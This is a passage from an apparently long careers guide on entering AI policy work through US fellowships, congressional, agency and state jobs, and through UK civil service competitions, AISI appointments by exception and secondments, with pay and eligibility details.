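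Horizon and TechCongress count career outcomes differently. Horizon reports that more than 90 per cent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. TechCongress reports that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or other civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. If TechCongress counted jobs as broadly as Horizon does, its figure would probably be close to Horizon's. For someone who wants to stay in Congress, the share of fellows who become congressional staff is more useful. TechCongress had placed 123 fellows by June 2025, and TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35, or about 28 per cent, had become congressional staff by that December.

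The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs older and broader fellowships in Congress and federal agencies. Applicants must be US citizens and normally need a doctorate, though engineers can qualify with a master's degree and three years' experience. Placements start in September and last a year. Host agencies pay for most executive branch placements, so applicants should ask which agencies still have money for them.

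Scientific societies choose and pay for many of the congressional fellows who train alongside those from AAAS, which gives physicists and engineers another chance at a fellowship. For 2026–27 the American Physical Society offered its members $88,992, according to the University of Illinois' *Now Open*. IEEE-USA, an engineering body, sends members to Congress or the State Department. Applications close early, as its *2026-2027 Fellowship Applications Due Friday, 9 January 2026* shows.

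The General Services Administration (GSA) employs established technologists as Presidential Innovation Fellows and lends them to other agencies for a year, sometimes two. GSA announced a 2026 class of 17 at ten agencies, including NIST, which tests AI models, and the Executive Office of the President. The programme interviews applicants for skills and behaviour, and then agencies choose from those who pass. The salary was $163,964 in January 2024, according to the programme's *Common questions*. The host agency pays GSA about $380,000 a year, according to the programme's form for agencies. At that price, agencies mostly ask for someone to lead a particular project, such as software that speeds up building permits. A fellow at NIST could do work relevant to AI risk, but a typical placement may not involve any.

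### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for up to two years. OPM wanted 1,000 people in the first intake, and 25,000 expressed interest, according to The American Bazaar.

OPM assesses applicants and gives agencies a shared list of those who pass, as Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) explains. The agencies choose whom to hire and pay their salaries. This should save each agency from running its own competition, but hiring has still been slow. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that agencies had hired about 200 people by May, but only ten had started work. The number working reached about 60 in June and 500 in mid-November.

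Officials disagree about the cause. The Energy Department's chief information officer pointed to slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's cloud security programme, blamed veterans' preference, the legal advantage former military personnel have in federal hiring. He spent time on administrative leave after saying so on LinkedIn. OPM still expects to reach its goal. It is hiring for the Tech Force on a rolling basis, so this is one of the few routes a technologist can try in December 2026 without waiting for an annual deadline.

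Tech Force is a weak route into AI policy, though. Recruits mostly build software and modernise data, and many work in separate Tech Force teams with few chances to meet the officials who write rules. OPM does not necessarily expect them to stay in government, according to Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Someone who joins to get into policy would do better to ask for a post inside an existing unit.

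| Programme | Experience | Length | Yearly pay | Who pays | Latest intake | Next chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, main level | PhD or 3+ years | 12 months, renewable | $130,000 | Horizon | 35 in 2026, all levels | Probably summer 2027 |
| TechCongress, senior level | 8+ years | 12 months, plus an optional month | $96,750 | TechCongress | 15 in 2026, both levels | Summer 2027 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Established technologists | 1 year, sometimes 2 | $163,964 (2024) | GSA, which the host repays | 17 in 2026 | Check with GSA |
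| US Tech Force | Mostly early career | 1–2 years | Up to about $200,000 | Host agency | About 500 by November 2026 | Open now |

### Programmes that have closed or may have

The Presidential Management Fellows programme was for decades the standard way for people with new graduate degrees to enter federal agencies. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the Office of Personnel Management to end it, but 80,000 Hours still lists it as a way into White House offices. The loss of the programme matters most to policy graduates, because the Tech Force is mainly for people who can write software.

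The future of the US Digital Corps, a GSA programme for early-career technologists, is less clear. It had a better record than most at keeping people in government. In Kuang (2026), *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*, the programme's director reports that 87 per cent of the 71 people who finished this summer were staying on in full-time government jobs. But the announcement included no call for new applicants.

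TechCongress also once ran an AI Safety Fellowship in the executive branch, with a stipend of $190,000, but said at the time that it would not repeat it. Old articles about fellowships stay online for years, so the only safe way to confirm that a fellowship is still open is to find an application page with a future deadline.

### Working for Congress without a fellowship

Each of the 535 voting members of Congress hires their own staff and sets their pay within an office budget, and committees hire separately. Many new staff start by answering phones and letters and take on policy subjects later. Former fellows can often skip this stage. For example, when Connor Sandagata's TechCongress fellowship ended in 2025, he became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, covering AI and export controls.

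Vacancies often go to people the staff already know. 80,000 Hours considers 20 to 30 informal conversations normal for someone trying to enter a new part of Washington. Working on a winning candidate's campaign can also lead to a job. The best time to look is just after an election, when new members of Congress have whole offices to staff. The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so some of those offices are hiring now.

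Committee jobs are harder to get, so people commonly start on the personal staff of a member who is active on AI, learn how bills move through Congress, and then apply to a committee. The majority party decides which bills a committee considers and gets most of its staff budget. A job with the minority can still be good preparation, since the minority's staff may be writing the bills after the next election.

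### Agency jobs

Agencies advertise most career posts on the USAJOBS website. In an ordinary competition, human resources staff screen and rank the applicants, apply veterans' preference, and send the hiring manager a shortlist. A good candidate can therefore be rejected before anyone who understands AI reads the application. Applicants should describe their experience in the advert's terms, because a screener may not see that three years of evaluating language models counts as "testing and assessment".

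Special hiring authorities let agencies skip parts of this process. With direct-hire authority, an agency still has to advertise the job, but it can choose a qualified person without ranking the applicants or applying veterans' preference. Other authorities let agencies hire specialists for a fixed term or pay them outside the standard scale. Agencies can also borrow people from universities, nonprofits and state governments through Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignments. Applicants benefit from asking which authority an agency is using, because it can determine how long the job lasts and whether they can later move to a permanent post.

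In August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies to put technology hiring at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33 per cent of outside hires be early-career (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). This should create more openings, though not more influence for people in junior posts.

### Political appointments

The US government has roughly 4,000 political appointees, according to the older guide by 80,000 Hours. The most senior need Senate approval, which can take months, but special assistants and many advisers do not. The White House personnel office checks candidates' loyalties as well as their qualifications, and people who worked on the president's campaign or know a senior appointee have a large advantage.

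Political appointments are hard to plan for because they depend on elections. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so someone who takes a post in the spring of 2027 would have less than two years in it. A Democrat has almost no chance of an appointment before that term ends, but could spend the time at a think tank or in Congress preparing for the next administration. Appointments suit people who already have party ties, a reputation and expertise in a subject, though others can work towards one.

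### State government

State government jobs can matter a lot. In 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which Congress had not required. 80,000 Hours recommends looking for jobs in legislatures, governors' offices and the agencies that carry out AI laws in California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington state.

State legislatures vary much more than these recommendations suggest. The California legislature works for most of the year and employs many specialist staff. The Texas legislature meets for 140 days every other year, and its next session starts on 12 January 2027. An AI adviser who arrives there in the July after a session may have no bill to work on for 18 months.

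Govern For America helps recent graduates get full-time state government jobs with a minimum commitment of two years. According to its *FAQs*, the government that hires them sets and pays their salary. The programme adds training and contacts. Applicants should first check that it is recruiting in their state. Someone who had written or enforced a state AI law would know more about AI regulation in practice than most people in Washington, even if Congress later overrode that law.

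### Citizenship, clearance, party and job security

Most federal jobs are open only to US citizens. TechCongress also accepts people eligible for DACA, which protects some immigrants who arrived as children. Horizon's main fellowship requires only the right to work in the United States, but non-citizen fellows will probably have to work at a think tank. The American Political Science Association (APSA) also accepts non-citizens with permission to work for its congressional fellowship, which paid $66,000 for nine and a half months in 2025–26, according to APSA's *Prospective Fellow Resources*. Some congressional offices can hire permanent residents, although 80,000 Hours warns that these jobs are even harder for them to get.

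A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. Candidates cannot apply for one on their own, and an agency has to sponsor the application after making a job offer. Investigators then look into the candidate's finances, drug use and foreign contacts. This can take from a few months to more than a year, and longer for someone who has lived abroad. Agencies usually make a tentative offer first and a final one after the checks, and candidates should not resign from their current job until they have the final offer.

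Whether applicants need a security clearance depends on the route. Presidential Innovation Fellows must pass a background check, and some placements require more. TechCongress fellows do not need a clearance, but committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to take fellows without one. Horizon preferred Rapid Response applicants who already had a clearance because they could start sooner. Fellows can work at a think tank while they wait for a clearance. Brian O'Neil, a Horizon fellow, began at the Council on Strategic Risks before a planned move to the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*.

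Party affiliation can keep a person out of jobs years later. 80,000 Hours warns that a past donation to one party can rule someone out of many posts under the other, and anyone can look up federal donations of more than $200 online. Fellowships are nonpartisan, but a fellow who spends a year working for a Republican senator will look partisan to a Democratic office. Someone without strong party loyalties may prefer to start at a nonpartisan think tank or in a technical agency job.

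Career officials who work on policy can no longer be as sure of keeping their jobs when the administration changes. In January 2025 Trump revived a plan to move policy-related career posts into a separate category, now called Schedule Policy/Career, in which officials lose most of their rights to appeal against dismissal. The administration has estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 posts. A job writing export controls is much more likely to be included than one measuring how AI models behave. Before accepting a policy post, a candidate should ask whether it is in this category or whether the agency has proposed moving it there. New federal employees in any category also have few protections during their probationary period.

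### A machine-learning engineer goes to Congress

A US citizen with five years' experience as an engineer who decides in December 2026 to try policy work will have missed the 2027 rounds of both Horizon and TechCongress. They can use the next six months to find out whether the work appeals to them by reading AI bills, explaining one technical problem in two pages, and talking to former fellows. They can do this without leaving their job, and drop the idea if they find it tedious.

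In the summer of 2027 the engineer applies to both programmes. If the programmes keep to their present calendars, TechCongress would get the engineer into Congress sooner, because it would start in January 2028, about six months before Horizon. Horizon pays more and may renew the placement for a second term.

If the engineer chooses TechCongress, the next decision comes in February 2028, when offices make offers. A committee is the better choice for drafting AI legislation. A personal office may offer more time with the member, but also more work on unrelated subjects. Before accepting, the engineer should ask whether the office has ever hired a fellow permanently and whether it expects to have the money to do so.

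Early-career fellows in the 2027 round finish in October, with an optional extension to mid-November. If the engineer's round follows the same calendar, the funding would run out around the election on 7 November 2028, when many offices do not yet know whether they will exist in January. With enough savings for three months without pay, the engineer could wait for new members to start hiring.

This path requires no clearance or policy experience, and it gets a technical person working with lawmakers in little over a year. It most often stalls when the fellowship ends. An office that welcomed free help may not have a salary to offer, and the engineer may prefer to return to industry for the pay. TechCongress itself says that fellows rarely get a law passed, so the engineer may also have little to show for the year.

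### A policy graduate goes from think tank to committee to agency

Suppose a student will finish a master's in public policy in May 2027. The Presidential Management Fellows programme would once have been an obvious choice. Instead, the student starts applying in January for research assistant jobs at Washington think tanks. Wildeford's *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy* listed several such openings in 2025, including researcher posts paying $81,000 to $220,000 that asked for at least a year's experience. The student could fall back on Horizon's junior fellowship, but if it keeps this year's calendar, a student who applied in August 2027 would not start until summer 2028.

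Between mid-2027 and late 2028, the graduate should become useful on one narrow subject. Export controls on chips would be a good choice, because congressional committees and the Commerce Department both work on them. Short papers that answer a question from a congressional office will help more than a long, unsolicited report.

The graduate moves to Congress after the November 2028 election. Few committees hire people new to Congress, so the graduate applies both to committees and to the offices of members who sit on them. Someone who joins a member's personal office in early 2029 might reach a committee in 2030. Moving to Congress also means choosing a party, which will affect which jobs are open to the graduate for years.

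By 2031 the graduate could move to the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. They could apply well above entry level because they had negotiated the law that the bureau carries out. If their party holds the White House, they could instead seek a political appointment, which would probably give them more influence but end by January 2033. A career post could last longer, depending on how the government treats policy officials at that time.

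Each job on this path prepares the graduate for the next, and none depends on winning a fellowship. Many people stall at the think tank, where they can keep publishing for years without meeting anyone who might hire them. Others lose a committee job when the majority changes, or wait months for an agency to complete its checks. Reaching an agency this way also takes about four years, so a graduate who expects the most important decisions on AI to be made before 2030 should treat the committee job as the goal, or look for a state post in 2027.

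## Getting a job in the UK government

British government departments have to advertise most of their jobs and offer each one to the best applicant, so a newcomer can get in without a fellowship or party connections. The process can be too slow for people whom AI companies also want to hire. AISI, the government's AI testing institute, therefore hired some of its specialists through an exception to this rule. Such appointments are normally limited to two years.

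### Fair and open competition

The rule comes from the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, and an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, oversees it. The Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* divides the rule into three parts. "Merit" means the job goes to the best available person, judged against published criteria. "Fair" means assessors treat everyone consistently and without bias. "Open" means the department advertises the job publicly and lets anyone apply.

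A panel of at least two people assesses the candidates, ranks those who could do the job, and recommends the one at the top. A minister with an interest in the post can agree the job description and meet shortlisted candidates with someone from the Commission present, but cannot sit on the panel or add a preferred candidate to the shortlist. Ministers can ask a panel to reconsider, but rarely do. The Institute for Government's *Civil service recruitment* notes that David Cameron once blocked the appointment of a permanent secretary, the top official in a department.

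People from outside the civil service win a minority of senior posts. In 2024–25, Civil Service Commissioners chaired 166 competitions, mostly for directors and above, with about 70 applicants each. Existing civil servants made up 74 per cent of appointees, up from 65 per cent a year earlier, according to the Civil Service Commission (2025). Some senior competitions are open only to officials, so outsiders probably win a larger share of the competitions they can enter.

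Vacancies have also fallen. The civil service took in 42,855 new entrants in 2025–26, down from 44,310 the year before, and turnover was at its lowest for five years (Civil Service World, *Civil Service Statistics*, 2026).

### How an advertised campaign runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, advertised a policy job, *Strategy Lead*, at £54,415 to £64,995 for someone to lead its advice to ministers on AI security. Applicants sent a CV and a statement of up to 750 words about their experience of government, a sensitive or urgent piece of work they had handled, and why they wanted the job.

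Assessors then sift the applications by comparing them with the advertised criteria and rejecting the weaker ones. AISI warned that it would sift on CVs alone if it received a large number of applications. An applicant who puts their best evidence only in the statement could therefore be rejected before anyone reads it.

Those who passed the sift faced three interviews. The first was a 20-minute screening call. For the second, candidates wrote a ministerial briefing of up to two pages on an AI issue and came ready to defend it. AISI encouraged them to use AI for the briefing but wanted to know which model and prompts they had used. This interview also tested "behaviours", the civil service's term for ways of working such as making effective decisions. Candidates prepare an example for each behaviour and describe the situation, the task, what they did and the result. The third was an informal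 conversation with AISI's leaders.

The successful candidate still has to pass a criminal record check, a check against a database of people dismissed for fraud, and security vetting before the department can appoint them. As in the US, it is safer not to resign from a current job until these checks are complete. Good candidates who are not chosen may go on a reserve list for 12 months, during which the department can offer them a similar job without another competition.

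Candidates have little room to negotiate pay. AISI expected new entrants to start at the bottom of the range, as with its research jobs, and departments need the Commission's approval to pay more than 20 per cent above the advertised salary.

### Policy jobs for newcomers

The Strategy Lead job was open to the public, but AISI wanted a "seasoned Whitehall operator" with a deep understanding of how government works. Someone who had spent years at a think tank briefing officials might be able to argue that they qualified, but a machine-learning researcher with no government experience probably could not, however well they understood the risks.

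More junior policy jobs require less experience of government, and AISI is big enough to have a range of them. It had around 250 staff, including experienced civil servants, researchers and engineers, according to *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advert from when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Other departments also need people who can explain AI to ministers. A newcomer might do better to spend two years in one of those, then apply to AISI with the experience it asks for.

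The Fast Stream is the civil service's main graduate programme. It hires through open competition, usually once a year in the autumn, and moves recruits between postings to prepare them for management. It gives a good grounding in how departments work. But recruits have limited control over where they go, so they may get only one posting related to AI, or none. A graduate who wants to work on catastrophic risk straight away should apply for specific jobs as well.

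### Appointment by exception

The 2010 Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments from fair and open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it, or so that the civil service can take part in a government employment scheme. The Commission's *Exceptions* page, updated in August 2026, lists ten categories of exception.

| Exception | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 1. Temporary appointments | Up to two years in a job that is too urgent or too short for a full competition |
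| 2. Government employment programmes | Up to two years for people whose circumstances make it hard for them to compete |
| 3. Secondments | Up to two years on loan from an outside employer |
| 4. Highly specialist skills | Up to two years for people with skills the civil service lacks |
| 5. Former civil servants | A return within five years, at the same grade or lower |
| 6. Northern Ireland Civil Service | Transfers of officials first hired through competition |
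| 7. Other public bodies | Transfers from bodies the Commission has accredited |
| 8. Transfers of organisations, non-TUPE | A team moves into the civil service with its staff |
| 9. Transfers of organisations, TUPE | The same, where employment law gives staff an automatic right to move |
| 10. Conversion to permanency | Some junior staff hired under Exceptions 1 and 2 become permanent after 12 months |

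In 2024–25, departments appointed 4,498 people by exception and 56,194 through competition, so exceptions accounted for about 7 per cent of appointments. Exceptions matter more for AI specialists, because the first and fourth categories fit people who are scarce and needed quickly.

Departments can make many of these appointments on their own authority. They need the Commission's approval for appointments lasting more than two years, or if the same person had another fixed-term appointment by exception in the previous 12 months. They also need it for anyone at director level (Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service) or paid as much as a director, including an engineer who manages nobody. The bottom of that pay band was £88,000 in 2018 and was due to rise to £105,000 this year, according to Civil Service World's *Promotion avoidance, pay tourism and AI-generated applications* (2026).

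The Civil Service Commission considered 442 exceptions between January and November 2025, 176 of them at or above Pay Band 2, according to its *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025).

Ministers or officials could use exceptions to give jobs to friends and allies. After several appointments attracted attention in summer 2024, the Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had made on their own authority that July and August. It was largely satisfied with how departments made these decisions, but recommended six improvements, including clearer justifications and several stages of sign-off. In a follow-up in December 2025, it judged that only about half of the organisations had carried out the recommendations in full.

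### How the AI Security Institute hired specialists

In 2024, AISI asked the Civil Service Commission for help recruiting some of the most sought-after people in AI. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), these candidates were used to starting work within a week of applying. A week is barely long enough for a department to advertise a job, and it must also sift, interview and vet the applicants.

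DSIT, AISI's parent department at the time, said fair and open competition would be difficult because the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and needed technical skills it couldn't find elsewhere in government.

The Commission responded by piloting class approvals. A department that needs permission for an exception normally has to request it for each person. A class approval covers several appointments within agreed conditions, and the department can get it before knowing who it will appoint. The Commission also grants bulk approvals, which cover a group of people the department has already named.

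AISI's conditions specified the type of role and how it had to choose people, including through technical and behavioural interviews. AISI also had to report its appointments to the Commission, which monitored whether it kept to the conditions. The pilot began with a small number of people. As the Commission gained confidence in AISI's processes, it expanded the pilot, increased the number of exceptions DSIT could make, and extended the approach to other organisations.

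The one-week figure is what candidates expected and may not be how long the AI Security Institute (AISI) usually takes to hire. For technical jobs, its *Careers* page lists a CV and short statement, then one or two skills tests and two to four interviews. AISI adapts this process to the role and candidate, so someone with a competing offer should ask at the start how long it will take.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025 lists 15 AISI appointments under the arrangement. All were 24-month temporary appointments under Exception 1.

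| Kind of work | Job titles | Appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Research engineer (2), lead research engineer, software engineer (2), software engineering lead, software engineering manager | 7 |
| Research | Head of alignment, research lead, senior research scientist, societal resilience data scientist | 4 |
| Testing, security and coordination | Head of testing, chief information security officer, technical programme manager, technical engagement lead | 4 |

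Almost half of these jobs were in engineering, so AISI may suit good programmers who haven't had research careers. None was an ordinary policy job. The "Pay Band 2" label can refer to salary as well as rank, which probably explains why the list includes research engineers.

AISI was also the only organisation using a class approval to hire people who had no other employer to go back to. The other 18 entries, from bodies such as the Foreign Office and the competition regulator, were all secondments.

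The list is an incomplete record of AISI's hiring in those six months. Six of the 15 entries are dated 24 October, after the period had ended. The Commission also leaves out people below the pay threshold and anyone whose name is confidential. DSIT's *Response* to questions about exceptions in the summer of 2024 shows that AISI was also using them for mid-grade technical staff.

The Commission says that AISI got its specialists without lowering standards. That is plausible, since candidates had to pass several interviews, and a slower process might have lost many of them to companies. But the Commission is judging an arrangement it helped to design, and the list does not show how many people AISI considered for each job. Under its rules, the Commission can take complaints from applicants who think a competition was unfair, but not complaints about exceptions.

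Anyone offered a technical job at AISI should ask whether it is an appointment by exception, and whether the arrangement still applies now that responsibility for AISI is moving out of DSIT. The answers affect what happens when the contract ends.

### What happens at month 24

The first appointments on the 2025 list will reach two years in about April 2027. Each person will then need a permanent job or an extension to stay.

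The usual way to stay permanently is to win an open competition. The person already in the job knows the work and can point to results, but they get the permanent job only if the panel ranks them above every other applicant. Advertising and interviewing also take time, so someone whose contract ends in April should already be asking whether AISI plans to make the job permanent and when it will be advertised.

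A specialist can almost never convert the appointment directly into a permanent one. Exception 10 allows this for people hired under Exception 1, but only in the two most junior administrative grades and only through a fair, merit-based process. The Commission can approve other appointments in exceptional circumstances, but turning down another job in the hope of that would be unwise.

The Civil Service Commission must approve any extension beyond two years, and it has granted some. Its *December 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) includes retrospective approval of an extension for an industry secondee working on consumer credit at the Treasury. An extension gives AISI time to run a competition or finish a project, but the person still has no permanent job when it ends.

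Returning to the civil service is also harder for people hired by exception. Former civil servants can return without a competition within five years, but only if they were originally hired through one. A researcher who joined AISI under Exception 1 and left after two years would not qualify. For the first 12 months after they left, the department would also need the Commission's approval to rehire them by exception for another fixed term.

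A two-year contract can still suit someone who wants to work in government briefly and then return to research or industry. It is riskier for someone who has moved to Britain for the job, especially if their visa depends on it. Someone who wants a long career in government and has two similar offers is normally better off taking the one made through open competition.

### Nationality, residence and vetting

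AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Its other jobs follow the civil service nationality rules, which broadly admit UK and Irish nationals, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and many European nationals with settled or pre-settled status. An American engineer could therefore join AISI to test models but might not be eligible for a job advising ministers on the results.

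AISI's careers page lists indefinite leave to remain as one way to meet the rules, but under the Strategy Lead advert it counts only for people who were eligible to apply to the EU Settlement Scheme by the end of 2020. An American with permanent residence, for example, should ask the recruitment team before applying. DSIT also did not offer visa sponsorship for that job, so foreign applicants would have needed an existing right to work in the UK.

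Everyone who works with government assets goes through baseline checks. Some jobs also require national security vetting, which the employer has to request. AISI's page lists the length of UK residence usually required for each level.

| Level | Usual UK residence | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Counter Terrorism Check (CTC) | 2 years or more | A questionnaire and checks of criminal and security records |
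| Security Check (SC) | 2 years or more | The same, plus a check of the person's finances |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | 10 years or more | A much closer look, including a long interview about the person's private life |

The vetting requirement depends on the job. The Strategy Lead job required SC clearance, while some AISI jobs need no vetting. A researcher who recently moved to the UK may therefore be eligible for one technical job but not for another on a team that uses classified information. AISI describes the residence periods as usual rather than absolute, so a candidate who falls slightly short can ask whether AISI is flexible.

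### Special advisers

Special advisers are temporary civil servants who are exempt from the rules on fair and open competition. Ministers choose their own, with the Prime Minister's approval, and do not have to advertise the job. They usually pick people they know through the party, a campaign, a think tank or journalism. An AI expert without those contacts is unlikely to get the job by sending in a CV.

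It would make more sense to become useful to politicians who may need an adviser later. An MP who has to speak on an AI bill next week will remember someone who explained it clearly in two pages. This is easier from a think tank or a job in Parliament than from the civil service, where officials must stay out of party politics.

Henry de Zoete's career shows where a job as a special adviser can lead. He was a special adviser at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013 and later sat on the Cabinet Office's board. As the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024, he led the work on the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and on setting up AISI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He then became a senior adviser and visiting fellow at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. His time as a special adviser had no obvious connection to AI, but it taught him how ministers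 make decisions.

People can also move from party politics into an ordinary civil service job. Past political activity does not disqualify a candidate, but the hiring panel must check that they understand the need to be impartial and record how it did so. Once hired, they must serve ministers of any party equally well. Special advisers may not take part in hiring civil servants, so a candidate who knows one cannot properly get their help with an application.

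### Jade Leung's path

Jade Leung reached the centre of government through research and industry, without starting in a junior civil service job. After a doctorate in AI governance at Oxford, she led research and partnerships for nearly three years at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which she had helped to found. According to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025), she joined OpenAI in 2021. She started as a governance and policy adviser and rose to governance lead.

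In October 2023 Jade Leung left her job to become chief technology officer of the new institute. Perrigo reports in *Jade Leung* that she took a big pay cut because she wanted a public body to make the important decisions about AI, rather than the companies building it. She recruited staff and oversaw tests of whether models could help someone carry out a cyber, biological or chemical attack.

Leung became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI in August 2025 while keeping her job at AISI. She reported directly to the Prime Minister and the science secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). At the end of September 2026 she moved from both full-time roles to advisory ones at AISI and the AI Taskforce.

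Each job gave her something she could use in the next. As a researcher she had studied how governments might regulate AI, and at OpenAI she saw how a company handled the same questions. By the time she began advising the Prime Minister, she had spent almost two years testing the models he was asking about.

Her timing would be hard to repeat. AISI was being set up in 2023 and needed leaders immediately, but most of the senior jobs are now filled. Some senior roles still come up, such as the chief research officer job AISI has advertised, and in September the Cabinet Office promised a new AI adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course".

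Applicants for posts like these compete with people who already know the system well. Dunton (2026) reported in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* that when DSIT advertised for a permanent director general for AI in February, at up to £174,000, Ollie Ilott had been doing the job on an interim basis since the previous August. Ilott had also directed AISI and worked in the Prime Minister's private office, and he now runs the AI Taskforce. An outside expert who wants a job at that level may need to spend a few years in a less senior one first, or join a new team early, as Leung did.

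## Arranging a secondment into the UK civil service

A secondment lets a specialist from a company, university or charity work in a British department for a year or two without resigning. Unlike the people AISI hired on two-year temporary contracts, a secondee has an employer to go back to. The disadvantage is that the specialist, the home employer and the host must all agree on the terms, and any of them can stop the arrangement.

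Each department has its own procedure. The Welsh Government's *Secondment Policy* (2025) gives a good idea of how one works, because Welsh Government officials are civil servants and are covered by the same recruitment law.

### Secondment, loan, fixed-term job or consultancy

People often call any temporary job in government a secondment, but the term has a narrower meaning in the civil service.

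| Arrangement | Who employs the person | How the department gets them | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | An outside organisation | Exception 3, with or without a competition | They return to the home employer |
| Loan | Another government department | A move within the civil service | They return to their own department |
| Fixed-term job | The host department | Open competition, or an exception for temporary staff | The contract ends and they need a new job |
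| Consultancy | A consulting firm or the person's own company | The department buys a service | The contract ends |

Pay and pensions depend on who the employer is. Someone in a fixed-term job earns a civil service salary and can join the civil service pension scheme, whereas a secondee keeps the home employer's salary and pension. The Welsh Government bars secondees from applying for jobs that it advertises only to its own staff. Secondees still have to follow the Civil Service Code, which requires honesty and political impartiality.

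Self-employed consultants usually cannot be seconded, because they have no employer to second them. DSIT's secondment scheme, for example, excludes consultants who own their company and take their pay in dividends.

### Exception 3

Exception 3 of the *Recruitment Principles* lets a department take someone on secondment for up to two years without a fair and open competition. The version in force dates from April 2018. As with other exceptions, the Civil Service Commission must first approve a secondment longer than two years, a second exception for the same person within 12 months, or a secondee with a director's rank or pay.

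The pay condition is the most likely to affect AI specialists. The threshold has been £105,000 since 1 April 2026, according to the *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026). The Commission adjusts this figure for part-time work and applies it no matter who pays the salary. The threshold for two days a week is £42,000. A researcher on £120,000 a year earns £48,000 for those two days, so the department would need approval even if the work was fairly junior and the home employer paid the whole salary.

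A secondment counts as an exception even if the secondee won an open competition, so winning one does not remove the two-year limit or lead to a permanent job. This is probably because Exception 3 covers a type of appointment, however the department chose the person. The secondee still works for another organisation and leaves on a set date. Under older guidance published with the Civil Service's *Secondment Agreement* template, a secondment filled through open competition is not an exception and can last longer. Readers should follow the Commission instead, because it regulates these appointments.

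The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* for December 2025 lists 19 approvals, 16 of them for secondments. One was for a research scientist to spend 24 months at DSIT. The entry does not mention AI, but the post was probably at AISI, which was then part of DSIT and uses that job title. Although the scientist had won an open competition, the Commission recorded the appointment under Exception 3. The scientist had also had another exception in the previous 12 months, so this appointment would have needed approval at any salary.

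In the same month, the Commission let the environment and transport departments each take on a chief scientific adviser for 36 months, and the health department a director general for finance. All three had won open competitions. The Commission seems more willing to go beyond two years when other people had a chance to apply, though three cases are too few to be sure. Someone who hopes to stay for three years could ask the department to advertise the post and to request all three years at the start. The advert should mention secondment, because under Welsh Government policy the winner of an external competition can join on secondment only if the advert offered that option.

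### Finding a host and getting the employer's consent

Departments advertise some secondments on the Civil Service Jobs website or through professional networks. They can also approach a specialist directly, and specialists can suggest a placement themselves. Civil Service Careers' *Civil Service Secondments* advises being clear about why the move would be valuable, but open-minded about where to go.

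A busy official can act more easily on an offer to do a specific project than on an offer of general AI expertise. For example, a researcher at an independent evaluator might propose spending six months helping a team decide which tests a model should pass before the government buys it. The official could then show colleagues something close to a job description, and the researcher would soon find out whether anyone wanted the work.

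The home employer must agree to the secondment, so it is best to raise the idea before a host makes an offer. Managers will want to know who will do the person's usual work, how much of the salary the host will repay, and whether the person intends to come back.

For a part-time secondment, the two organisations also have to agree on how to divide the week. The civil service template bars secondees from working for their home employer during the secondment unless the agreement lists an exception. Someone who will still spend three days a week working for their home think tank needs that work listed as an exception.

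### The business case and approvals

The host manager then has to justify the secondment within the department. In the Welsh Government, the manager needs a graded post, money for the salary and travel, and a time-limited project or role that neither existing staff nor a permanent recruit could take on. The manager also sends the recruitment team a job description and proof of approval.

A secondee can speed this up by sending the manager a one-page description of the work and an accurate cost figure. Secondees usually count towards the home employer's headcount, according to Civil Service Careers' *GovXchange programme hosting a secondee*. A team with a budget but no permission to add staff may therefore find a secondment easier to arrange than a new job.

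If the secondment needs the Civil Service Commission's approval, the department must get it before the person starts. Since August 2026, the Commission has published monthly figures on how long these requests take to process, which can help in choosing a realistic start date. Some secondments also need approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, a minister who oversees public spending. The Treasury's control on senior pay applies above £174,000, so it could affect well-paid staff from AI companies.

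Departments sometimes forget to ask the Civil Service Commission for approval. The Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) for January lists two retrospective approvals, one for a government lawyer and one for a Treasury secondee who had needed approval for the first 12 months as well as for a 12-month extension. The Commission can approve an appointment after it has begun, but the department has still broken the rules. If the Commission refuses an extension, the secondee has to leave. A secondee whose salary is above the threshold should therefore ask to see the approval before starting.

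### Checks

Secondees go through the same checks as other new staff, and these can take longer than the rest of the process. The research funder UKRI (2025) advertised a DSIT policy fellowship for which the baseline check was expected to take four to six weeks. The Welsh Government estimates six to eight weeks for Security Check (SC) clearance, while the Foreign Office (FCDO, 2026) allows two to three months for its AI research fellows. Developed Vetting can take up to nine months, which makes it impractical for a one-year placement unless the person already has it.

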